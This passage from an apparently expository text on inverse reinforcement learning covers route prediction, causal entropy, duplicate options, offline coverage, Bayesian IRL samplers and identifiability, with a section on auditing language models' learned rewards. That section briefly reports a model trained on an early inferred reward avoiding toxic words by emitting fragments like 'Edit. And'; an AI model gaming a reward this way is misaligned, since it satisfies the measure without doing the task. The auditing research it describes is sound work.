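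The researchers compared the models on 7,403 held-out trips by real taxi drivers, predicting each route from its start and destination. The path model's most probable route shared at least 90 per cent of its distance with the driver's route on 52.98 per cent of trips, compared with 50.37 per cent for the action-based model in the form used for Bayesian IRL. When the researchers kept the action-based model's weights but predicted the route with the highest total reward, which removes label bias from the prediction, the figure rose only to 50.75 per cent. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the learned weights.

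The average log probability of a trip was −6.85 under the path model and −7.91 under the action-based one, so the path model made a typical trip nearly three times as probable. This comparison is less reliable than the route-matching results, because the paper's text refers to training trips while the caption of its results table refers to withheld ones. The path model was also fitted within a limited class of reasonably good paths, and leaving out bad paths can by itself raise the probability of the rest. The route-matching results slightly favour path competition for taxi drivers in one city.

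### When outcomes are random

A driver in a road network can choose a path, but in an environment with random transitions, an agent chooses only actions, and its path also depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for this case multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions. They assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail, with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A safe route always reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a bad state. The goal has a reward of 1 and the bad state has a reward of −100. Ignoring discounting, the safe route has weight e, the successful shortcut has weight e/2 and the failed shortcut has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut on a third of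 trips and almost always reach the goal, but the shortcut's actual expected reward is −49.5.

This matters for inference because the danger is why a sensible expert declines the shortcut. In the path model, making the bad state worse can't lower the shortcut's probability below a third, since the lucky path keeps its weight. Ten safe trips then have a likelihood of at most (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.017. The learner can exceed that only by adding a made-up reward to the state halfway along the safe route. It would then explain the expert's choice as a liking for the detour instead of a fear of the bad state.

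The fault lies in which entropy the method maximises. The entropy of a whole path, leaving out discounting, has two parts:

Σ H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) + Σ H(Aₜ | Sₜ).

The entropy of a distribution over trajectories has two parts, one from the randomness of the environment and one from the randomness of the agent's choices. Maximising their sum rewards the agent for actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced later, maximises only the second part, so the agent's choices depend only on what it knows when it makes them.

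We solve the problem by working backwards from the last step, where the agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)[Q(a) − log π(a)]. The best choice is the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, which achieves a value of log Σ exp(Q(b)). Averaging this value over random outcomes and passing it back one step at a time gives the soft Bellman equation. In the example, the shortcut's probability falls to about 10⁻²², and lowering the reward of the bad state reduces it further. The gradient is still the expert's feature totals minus the model's.

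Gleave and Toyer prove that causal entropy gives the same distribution as the path model when outcomes are certain. On the way from A to B, the junction where two paths split has a soft value that is log 2 higher than the value of either path, so two in three drivers head for it and each of the three paths gets a third of all drivers. Label bias therefore arises when the value of a junction is calculated without accounting for how many good paths lead on from it. Comparing actions state by state doesn't cause the bias by itself.

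### Counting similar options

Whether that number should matter depends on what the paths are. If the two paths that split are a coastal road and a mountain road, it is natural to predict that a third of indifferent drivers will take each path. If they are two lanes of one road, the action-based model's prediction of 50, 25 and 25 per cent looks right.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this duplicates problem in an online study where participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When the grid offered one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group also saw two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and just as short. The Boltzmann model, applied to whole paths, predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but the actual share was 41 per cent.

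Their own model, LESS, divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many other paths have similar features. Three nearly identical paths then count as roughly one option, and the model predicted 47.5 per cent. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could lie between the two predictions. Neither model predicted that participants would prefer one of the three right-hand paths to the other two.

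In IRL, the way a learner counts the options can reverse its conclusion. Suppose 41 per cent of choices go left. A learner that counts three separate paths on the right, each with about 20 per cent of choices, infers that the left path's reward is 0.73 higher than that of each right path. A learner that counts the right-hand side as one option infers that the right's reward is 0.36 higher than the left's. Both learners use the same observed choices and differ only in how they count what people did not choose.

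This problem arises throughout an open space because every path has countless close neighbours. Bobu and colleagues find that Boltzmann inference learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because they enlarge the normaliser, and too much from one with few. They simulated experts that followed either LESS or Boltzmann, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind, and the model that matched the expert inferred the true reward better. Correcting for duplicates therefore helps only if people treat similar paths as one option.

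The learner may not know all the alternatives. For a robot arm, nobody can sum over every possible movement, so practitioners use a random sample. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm carrying a coffee mug, and repeated each inference with ten different samples of alternatives. In a task where the arm had to keep away from a laptop, the conclusions drawn from a single demonstration differed noticeably between samples. They varied less with LESS than with Boltzmann for samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, and the difference disappeared at 300. But when the learner combined several demonstrations of the laptop task, Boltzmann was more consistent with the smallest samples.

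### What missing data leave undetermined

So far we have assumed that the learner knows where every action leads. In practice it often has to learn this from recorded data, and a record of an expert shows only where the expert's own actions led. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *Offline Inverse RL* that if some actions never appear in the data, even infinite data does not determine the feasible reward set.

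They propose two sets that the data do determine. The smaller contains the rewards that make the expert optimal wherever the unrecorded actions might lead, and the larger contains the rewards that make the expert optimal for at least one place they might lead. The true feasible set lies between them. At the original fork, suppose the observer knows that both end states are absorbing but doesn't know where a left turn leads. It might lead to the same place as a right turn, which would make the two turns equally good, so the larger set contains every reward. It might also lead to the other end state or back to the fork, so the smaller set requires y to be at least as high as both x and r0, whereas only y ≥ x was required when the observer knew the map.

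Recordings of another agent can narrow this gap. Lazzati and colleagues allow a second dataset from an agent that explores more widely and need not share the expert's aims. That agent's left turns are not evidence of what the expert wants, but they show what the expert declined by not turning left.

A state can also be missing from the record by chance. For an optimal expert, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* reduces estimating its chosen reward to identifying which states and actions the expert visits. If the expert enters a state on one trip in 100, a record of 100 trips has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a record of 300 trips has a 5 per cent chance. A learner that treats the record as complete would then class the state as unvisited.

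Some methods fill such gaps by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a rule under which every action absent from all the demonstrations must fall short by at least a fixed margin. This rules out degenerate rewards, but it treats the left turn that an expert declined the same way as both roads at a second fork that nobody reached. No expert made a choice at the second fork, so the penalty there reflects only the designer's caution.

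Other papers explicitly assume the coverage they need. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the recovered reward using the errors in the estimated policy and Q-values. The bound requires the data to cover the states and actions of a reference policy, which the method uses to choose among equivalent rewards. If the reference policy sometimes turns left and the expert never does, the bound does not apply.

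*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for experts who follow the soft Bellman equation, the distribution of trajectories determines the reward up to shaping and up to changes where the expert goes with probability zero. These experts sometimes err, because they give every action some probability. With finitely many states and actions, they will therefore eventually cover everything that any policy could reach, and only unreachable places have probability zero.

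However, "eventually" can be a long time. In the three-road example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and β = 0.5, the expert takes the worst road about once in 8,200 trips. If there were a second fork beyond it, an observer would need about that many trips to see a single choice there. With β = 0.1, the expert would take the worst road on about one trip in ten, but each choice would be weaker evidence of the expert's preferences. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this trade-off and tries to avoid it by pooling data from experts with different aims, so that one expert's trips can cover roads that another rarely takes.

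The method assumes that a few shared patterns account for everyone's choice probabilities. Suppose there is only one pattern, and one commuter's odds of choosing the train over the bus are 2 to 1 at one station and 3 to 1 at another. If a second commuter's odds at the first station are 4 to 1, the square of the first commuter's, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 at the second station, even though the data contain none of the second commuter's trips there. The assumption is an approximation, but according to the paper, researchers can test it because it concerns choices and not hidden rewards. With more patterns, such as one for speed and one for cost, the commuters who use a station must differ enough for the model to tell the patterns apart. Pooling commuters' data does not help at a station that none of them uses.

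## Bayesian IRL

Maximum likelihood IRL returns one reward, even when many others fit almost as well, and after ten right turns at the fork it has no finite estimate to return. Bayesian IRL instead gives every candidate reward a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible each reward was before the expert acted, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the behaviour. Bayes' theorem turns the result into the posterior:

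P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour).

The denominator is the same for every reward and makes the posterior add up to one.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a four-state example. The expert keeps returning to state s1, where its action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s1 itself, or it may value s2 or s3, which it can reach from s1. All three explanations are reasonable, so Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards.

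They assume that the expert is trying to maximise its reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Given the reward, the observed choices are then independent, and the likelihood has one factor per choice:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Z.

Bayesian IRL models the expert's actions as Boltzmann choice applied to the optimal Q-values, the variant that Ratia and colleagues later tested. Unlike Ng and Russell's linear program, it doesn't need a complete policy or an expert who never makes mistakes.

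### A normaliser that depends on the reward

Ramachandran and Amir then multiply the factors together and treat all the Zs as one constant. Their posterior is

P(R | behaviour) ∝ exp(β Σ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) × P(R).

Z is the sum Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s, b)), which changes with the reward, so unlike a constant, it does not generally cancel when the observer compares two rewards.

Suppose the expert turns right once at the fork, with r0 = 0 and β = 0.5. The right turn has a Q-value of 81 under a first reward with x = 10 and y = 9, and 9 under a second with x = 0 and y = 1. Without the sum, the first reward scores about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as high as the second, even though it makes going left optimal. With the sum, the right turn has a probability of 0.011 under the first reward and 0.989 under the second.

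Without the sum, the score can even favour a degenerate reward. If the record contains one choice from each of the fork's three states, the exponent is β(r0 + 10x + 19y), which is highest within the bounds when the reward is Rmax everywhere.

The flawed score can still lead to sensible behaviour, but uninformative steps can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose that all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally plausible initially. After one right turn, the average value of y under the unnormalised posterior is 0.78, while the average value of x stays at zero, so a planner using the averages goes right. Now suppose the same expert is also recorded taking two steps after starting in the left-hand state. Both actions there have the same effect, so these steps provide no evidence about the expert's preferences, and they leave the posterior unchanged when the score includes the sum. Without the sum,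 they raise the average of x to 0.90, and the planner goes left.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this exponential form an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Their version divides by the sum over actions and puts a prior on β, which Ramachandran and Amir treat as known. Choi and Kim also divide by this sum, but they present the normalised formula as the original likelihood. Later work on Bayesian IRL generally uses the normalised form, as do the calculations below.

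### Priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for different problems. Most of these priors treat the rewards of different states as independent. An observer with no other information can use a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero is more suitable. The Laplace has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. For tasks with a goal, where a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones, they propose a Beta prior that favours values near the two ends of the range.

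They also mention a prior that gives every real number the same weight, for observers who do not want to choose Rmax. This prior fails at the fork because the likelihood after ten right turns stays close to 1 however large y − x becomes, so the total weight is infinite and no posterior exists. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* similarly rules out the constant prior because the feasible set is unbounded.

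The same paper objects that the seemingly neutral bounded uniform prior favours some policies over others. In one version of the fork, turning left leads to a second fork with end states worth b and c, and turning right leads to an end state worth y. Under a uniform prior, each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so the observer assigns probability two thirds to a left turn before seeing any behaviour. The paper proposes priors that make every deterministic policy equally probable. But an observer who believes the three rewards are independent and drawn from the same distribution has good reason to expect a left turn. A prior that is uniform over rewards is generally not uniform over policies, so the observer has to choose which of the two should be uniform.

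The Laplace prior connects Bayesian IRL to Ng and Russell's linear program. The logarithm of a Laplace density falls in proportion to |R(s)|, so maximising the log posterior subtracts an L1 penalty, as the program does. Ramachandran and Amir state that the program returns the most probable reward under this prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. They omit the proof, and the fork example suggests that only the penalty matches exactly. The program's score rises in proportion to the gap in value between actions, so when λ is small, its solution pushes rewards to the bound. The logarithm of a Boltzmann probability levels off as the gap grows, so no bound is needed. After one right turn, with β = 0.5 and a penalty of 1 per unit of reward, the most probable value of y − x is 0.28.

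Choi and Kim extend the idea to several other methods by replacing the likelihood with exp(βf), where f is each method's measure of fit. In their scheme, margin planning without its loss function corresponds to a Gaussian prior, while policy matching and maximum entropy IRL correspond to uniform priors. The scheme makes the methods easier to compare because it separates assumptions about rewards from the measure of fit. It is weaker as a justification, since almost any score with a penalty can be written this way, whether or not exp(βf) describes how experts behave.

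### What the posterior learns at the fork

Suppose that x and y have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and that β is 0.5. The likelihood depends only on the difference y − x. Under these priors the difference and the sum x + y are independent, because

Cov(y − x, y + x) = Var(y) − Var(x) = 0.

The data therefore update the observer's beliefs about y − x but leave beliefs about x + y unchanged.

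After ten right turns, the average of y − x is about 1.5, and its standard deviation has fallen from 1.41 to about 0.78. The average is finite because of the prior, whereas maximum likelihood gave no finite estimate. The average of x + y is still 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and r0 also keeps its prior distribution. More trips would narrow the distribution of y − x further without changing those of x + y and r0.

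The prior also determines how the learned difference in reward divides between the two roads, as the bounds did in Ng and Russell's program. With equal variances, the average rewards are about −0.76 for x and 0.76 for y, so the expert seems to dislike the left as much as it likes the right. If the prior variance for y were three times that for x, three quarters of the difference would appear as a higher y and one quarter as a lower x.

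Bayesian IRL thus represents this ambiguity in the posterior rather than removing it. The posterior shows that y − x is fairly well known and x + y is not, provided the method for computing it preserves that distinction.

### PolicyWalk

Calculating a posterior exactly is rarely possible when there are many states. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that wander through the possible rewards and spend time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of rewards with spacing δ:

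1. Pick a random reward on the grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards at random as a proposal.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward, and check whether any action now beats the policy's own.
4. If one does, update the policy, starting the search from the old one.
5. Move to the proposed reward with probability 1 if its posterior is at least as high as the current one. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors.
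6. Repeat from step 2, counting the current reward again whenever the algorithm stays put.

With a uniform prior and ten right turns at the fork, a step from y − x = 1 to 0.8 lowers the likelihood from 0.895 to 0.764, so the algorithm takes it with probability 0.85, the ratio of the two. It always takes the reverse step. The algorithm uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it never needs the denominator in Bayes' theorem. Step 3 saves computation because a small change in the reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the Q-values of a fixed policy are easy to calculate.

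Ramachandran and Amir prove that with N states, a uniform prior and Rmax shrinking in proportion to 1/N, the chain gets close to the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N². They don't consider the condition on Rmax a real restriction because the observer can scale the rewards back up afterwards. However, shrinking the rewards without raising β makes the modelled expert more random, which changes the posterior. If β rises to compensate, their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with N. The proof also leaves out the reward-dependent sum.

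Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from Gaussian distributions. Some simulated experts had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the optimal policy, and others looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Compared with Ng and Russell's method, Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior substantially reduced both the distance from the true reward and the loss in value, though the paper gives these results only as graphs. In a 16-state MDP, the distribution of sampled rewards also looked similar to the actual distribution of rewards that produced the same behaviour.

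Another test used adventure games, where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. States that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, often have similar rewards. A prior that encodes this similarity gave significantly lower reward error than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis reported weaker results for PolicyWalk. In 100 random environments, its performance depended heavily on its starting reward. When they started it from Ng and Russell's solution, it made only a small, consistent improvement. Their own sampler produced policies that outperformed the demonstrator on average. This was possible because the demonstrator made Boltzmann errors, whereas the learner planned optimally for the reward it inferred. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing normaliser, though, because their sampler also estimated β and used a different prior.

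### Planning with the mean reward

A learner that has to act needs one policy, not a distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that it can plan with the mean of the posterior. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state is a sum of rewards weighted by expected discounted visits,

Vπ(s) = w(s, π) · R,

so its average over the posterior is w(s, π) · E[R]. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward, E[R]. It also has the lowest expected loss, because the loss is V\*(s) − Vπ(s) and the learner's policy does not affect V\*(s). The result carries over to a new environment if the reward stays the same. The visit weights change there, but values are still linear in the reward.

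Ramachandran and Amir state that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises expected loss under every norm, meaning for many ways of combining the losses in different states. Their proof works when the losses are added up, but the result can fail when only the largest loss counts. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are equally probable, and there are two separate forks, A and B. At A, going left loses 10 under R₁, and going right loses 11 under R₂. At B, going left loses 10 under R₂, and going right loses 11 under R₁. The optimal policy for the mean reward goes left at both forks, so its largest loss is 10 under either reward. Going left at A and right at B has a largest loss of 11 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, which averages 5.5.

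### The mean against the most probable reward

Choi and Kim argue against the posterior mean because it averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the behaviour. They prefer the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

One example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other sends it straight to the leftmost state. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the optimal policy always tries to move right. The observer sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer only the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The prior on each reward is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on the true value.

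An agent that plans with the posterior mean reward stays at the left end whenever it is there, which the expert did not do. With a uniform prior, the mean reward gives the wrong action in two states. The most probable reward gives the right policy in both cases.

The priors in this example favour the truth less than they appear to, because truncating the two Gaussians at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. The observer therefore starts by expecting nearly equal rewards, and the posterior mean partly reflects this. The error also depends on the assumption that the expert makes mistakes. For a completely known policy, the feasible set is convex, so if the posterior gave weight only to feasible rewards, its mean would be feasible too. The mean can fall outside the set only because the Boltzmann likelihood lets the posterior give some probability to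 rewards under which an observed action was a mistake.

A policy that differs from the expert's can also be the best one for a learner who knows less. In the earlier example of a recording that stops early, the left-hand road was worth 3 per step, and the two end states on the right were worth 4 and 0 in an order that only the expert knew. If both orders are equally probable, a learner who turns right and then guesses gets 2 per step on average, so it is better to turn left, which is also the optimal choice under the mean reward. The two orders tie for most probable, and a learner who assumes either one turns right.

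The posterior mean is therefore better for maximising expected reward, if the prior and the model of the expert are correct. The most probable reward often reproduces observed behaviour better, but Ramachandran and Amir warn that it may be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks, as in this example. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward is also the maximum likelihood estimate within the bounds, so it does not use the posterior's uncertainty.

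### Small reward errors and bad policies

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on grids divided into regions, each with its own reward weight. They drew the true weights from a zero-mean Gaussian. They gave each method ten 50-step trajectories from the expert and averaged the results over ten such datasets. The table shows the distance between the learned and true weights, and the loss in value, for a 24 × 24 grid with 36 weights.

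| Method | Reward error | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Most probable reward, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Most probable reward, Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Margin planning came close to the true weights but produced the worst policy of the six methods, while maximum entropy had the largest reward error and still produced a good policy. This can happen because weights that are all ten times too large still give a perfect policy, while weights near zero can be close to the true values but in the wrong order.

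Much of the apparent accuracy about rewards may come from the prior. Choi and Kim note that the methods using the correct Gaussian prior found weights close to the true ones. Their errors were between 2.30 and 2.40 with 576 weights, and between 3.11 and 3.17 with 1,024 weights. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, guessing zero for every weight, without using the expert's behaviour, would give errors of about 2.4 and 3.2. The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, which would make the errors of this guess about three times as large, but the close match suggests that 0.1 is the standard deviation. If so, these methods learned very little from the expert's behaviour about the size of the weights in the largest problems, even when the resulting policies were good.

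Under the Gaussian prior, the most probable reward did better than the mean on both measures in all four settings where both had results. Under the uniform prior, it lost less value in three of the four settings but had a higher reward error in all four. These results do not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, because the experts were optimal and the Boltzmann model gave some probability to mistakes they never made. The mean also came from MCMC, which took much longer to converge, so sampling error may explain some of the mean's disadvantage.

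A second test used a simulated car race with 3,150 states and weights for reaching the goal, leaving the track and driving at different speeds. Both estimates recovered a slow driver's preferences well, but they overstated a fast driver's preference for high speed about threefold. The true weight was 0.1, compared with 0.29 in the most probable reward and 0.32 in the mean. Because speed was rewarded too much, the car kept driving fast instead of finishing. The fast driver reached the goal in 20 steps on average, compared with 25 for the policy based on the most probable reward and 33 for the policy based on the mean.

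### Sampling values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk becomes slow in larger environments because each proposed reward may require a new optimal policy. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal Q-values and derives the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) maxᵦ Q\*(s′, b).

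Deriving a reward from Q-values takes a single step, whereas finding Q-values from a reward requires planning. The algorithm therefore proposes Q-values, then computes the likelihood from them and the prior from the reward they imply. It also multiplies the prior by a correction factor, because a distribution over rewards stretches or shrinks when converted into one over Q-values. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation lets the algorithm use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant rewards that are still plausible.

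On a grid with 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent draw from the posterior, and ValueWalk took 0.20. With 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds and ValueWalk took 0.77. A version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 18 seconds on the larger grid, so better proposals made sampling about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values made it about 24 times faster again. The samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly, which suggests that ValueWalk is faster without being less accurate.

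The small grid has a goal worth 10, where the episode ends, and an unsafe square worth −30. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior still gives some probability to a mildly negative reward at the goal, but only if other squares are also negative. The expert may head for the goal because it is rewarding or because ending the episode stops further losses. A single estimate of the reward would not show the second explanation.

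ValueWalk also handles continuous states, but it took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, while AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) took between one and five minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simple family of distributions. However, it learns only one estimate of the Q-values and ties the distribution over rewards to that estimate. On the small grid, the resulting distributions were so narrow that the true rewards of the goal and the unsafe square were extremely unlikely under them. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next.

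In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas by applying variational inference to the Q-values. Their method, QVIRL, explicitly represents the correlations between Q-values, because the data can determine the differences between actions' Q-values while leaving their overall level uncertain. QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, including in two Atari games. It learns its uncertainty only where it has data, so the researchers recommend adding trajectories from outside the expert's demonstrations.

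### Bayesian IRL on language models

Several researchers have used IRL to infer what a language model has been trained to favour. The "expert" is often a model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to produce text that earns a high reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses a maximum margin method to infer a single reward that separates toxic from non-toxic text, but reports that the ambiguity of IRL remains a weakness.

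*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) infers a distribution over rewards. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. One output of the model gives the Q-value of every possible token, and another gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward. As in AVRIL, training raises the likelihood of the demonstrated text, keeps the reward distribution close to the prior and penalises disagreement between rewards and Q-values. Cai and colleagues report better results than standard methods, both in training reward models and in using them to fine-tune language models. *X-KD* (2026) uses the same kind of objective to transfer abilities from one language model to another.

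Cai and colleagues present their method as a way to learn the reward of each text directly, not just differences in reward between texts. However, the likelihood of a token depends only on differences between Q-values at the same point in the text, so potential shaping leaves it unchanged. The prior therefore has to distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping. Like AVRIL, the method uses a single estimate of the Q-values, so its standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty about rewards.

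Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL to check what a model has learned. They trained language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward from pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model itself computes, with a Gaussian prior on the weights θ. The likelihood of a pair is

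P(trained completion preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ · Δφ)),

where Δφ is the difference in features and α acts as an inverse temperature. This is a Boltzmann choice between two options, so the normaliser has only two terms. Nobody could sum over every possible text. But the trained model never actually chose between the two completions, so the original model's output stands in for everything it declined. *IR³* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with one response from the trained model and several from the original, and acknowledges that different rewards can still produce the same policy.

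The inferred reward ranked the trained model's completion higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. In a similar test of helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. The predicted probabilities for pairs were off by only about 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

Bou and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use the posterior's uncertainty to spot unreliable judgements. They inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to detect the affected completions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, its mean scored about 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier was close to chance, which shows a practical advantage of having a distribution. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and how far a completion's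 features lay from the training data. This correlation is partly built in, because when the reward is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty about the weights produces more variance for completions with extreme features.

In another test, they used the mean inferred reward to train the original model. They had split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, the text was coherent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward can reproduce the training in the same setting. It does not show that the reward is the right one among those with similar effects, which is harder for an audit to establish.

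Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updating effectively eliminates the ambiguity because the volume of the posterior shrinks. The logarithm of their volume measure was −196 with one round and −897 with five, while pairwise accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five, so the difference must come from extra data or from the approximation.

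Their approximation also treats all the weights as independent, which can make an unresolved ambiguity look resolved. Suppose that the rewards x and y at the fork have priors with variance 1, and the data fix y − x to within 0.1. The true posterior is a long, narrow ridge, and the standard deviation of x + y is still 1.41. The best approximation with independent x and y has to fit inside the ridge, so it makes both rewards look precisely known and gives x + y a standard deviation of 0.14, although the data contain no information about this sum.

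## What unlimited data can and cannot determine

At the fork, no number of trips changes an observer's beliefs about x + y. To see how much of this kind of ambiguity an environment can contain, suppose the observer has unlimited data and the right model of the expert. The observer then knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as well as the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the inverse temperature β. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes every reward that is still possible when the expert is entropy-regularised, meaning it earns a bonus for acting unpredictably.

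If such an expert can get from any state to any other, the frequencies of its actions converge to the true probabilities as the recording grows.

### The soft Bellman equation

In each state, the expert maximises its expected Q-value plus the entropy of its choice, weighted by 1/β. (Cao and colleagues write λ for this weight.) As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the best choice is a Boltzmann policy, and the soft Bellman equation gives the value of the state:

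V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this equation has exactly one solution for each reward, using the same argument as for the ordinary Bellman equation.

The normaliser of the Boltzmann policy is exp(βV(s)), so π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Taking logarithms gives

V(s) = Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s) for every action a.

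### Every reward that fits

Substituting the definition of Q into this last equation and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Any reward that produces the observed policy must therefore have this form, with V as its value function. Cao and colleagues proved the converse, that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that still produces the observed policy.

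To check this, choose any v and define R by the formula. Then R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) equals (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Using this as the Q-value on the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation gives

(1/β) log Σₐ π(a | s) exp(βv(s)) = v(s) + (1/β) log Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s),

since the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. The equation has only one solution, so v is the reward's value function. Each action's advantage is then (1/β) log π(a | s), which makes π the expert's policy.

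Metelli and colleagues' formula for an optimal expert is almost the same, but it replaces (1/β) log π(a | s) with a term A(s, a), which can be zero or any negative number for a rejected action. An entropy-regularised expert's choices determine (1/β) log π(a | s) exactly, because the observer knows how often the expert takes each inferior action.

With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add to one. That leaves n free values, one v(s) for each state. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, unlimited data fix 300 of the 400 dimensions of the reward, whereas an optimal expert's policy fixes none. Potential shaping can change the reward along exactly the remaining 100 dimensions.

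Setting v to zero everywhere gives R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward values every state equally, so where its actions lead does not affect its choices. A perfect fit to unlimited data is therefore no evidence that a reward describes what the expert is trying to achieve.

### The fork with exact probabilities

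Suppose that β is 0.5 and the expert goes right on exactly 80 per cent of trips. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula must give the same r0 for both turns:

2 log 0.8 − 0.9v(right) = 2 log 0.2 − 0.9v(left).

The values of the two end states therefore differ by 2 log 4 / 0.9, about 3.08, so y − x is a tenth of this, 0.308. MLIRL gave the same difference for eight right turns in ten. Both v(s0), which sets r0, and the overall level of the two end values can take any value, so the rewards (1, 2, 2.308) and (−50, 0, 0.308) fit equally well.

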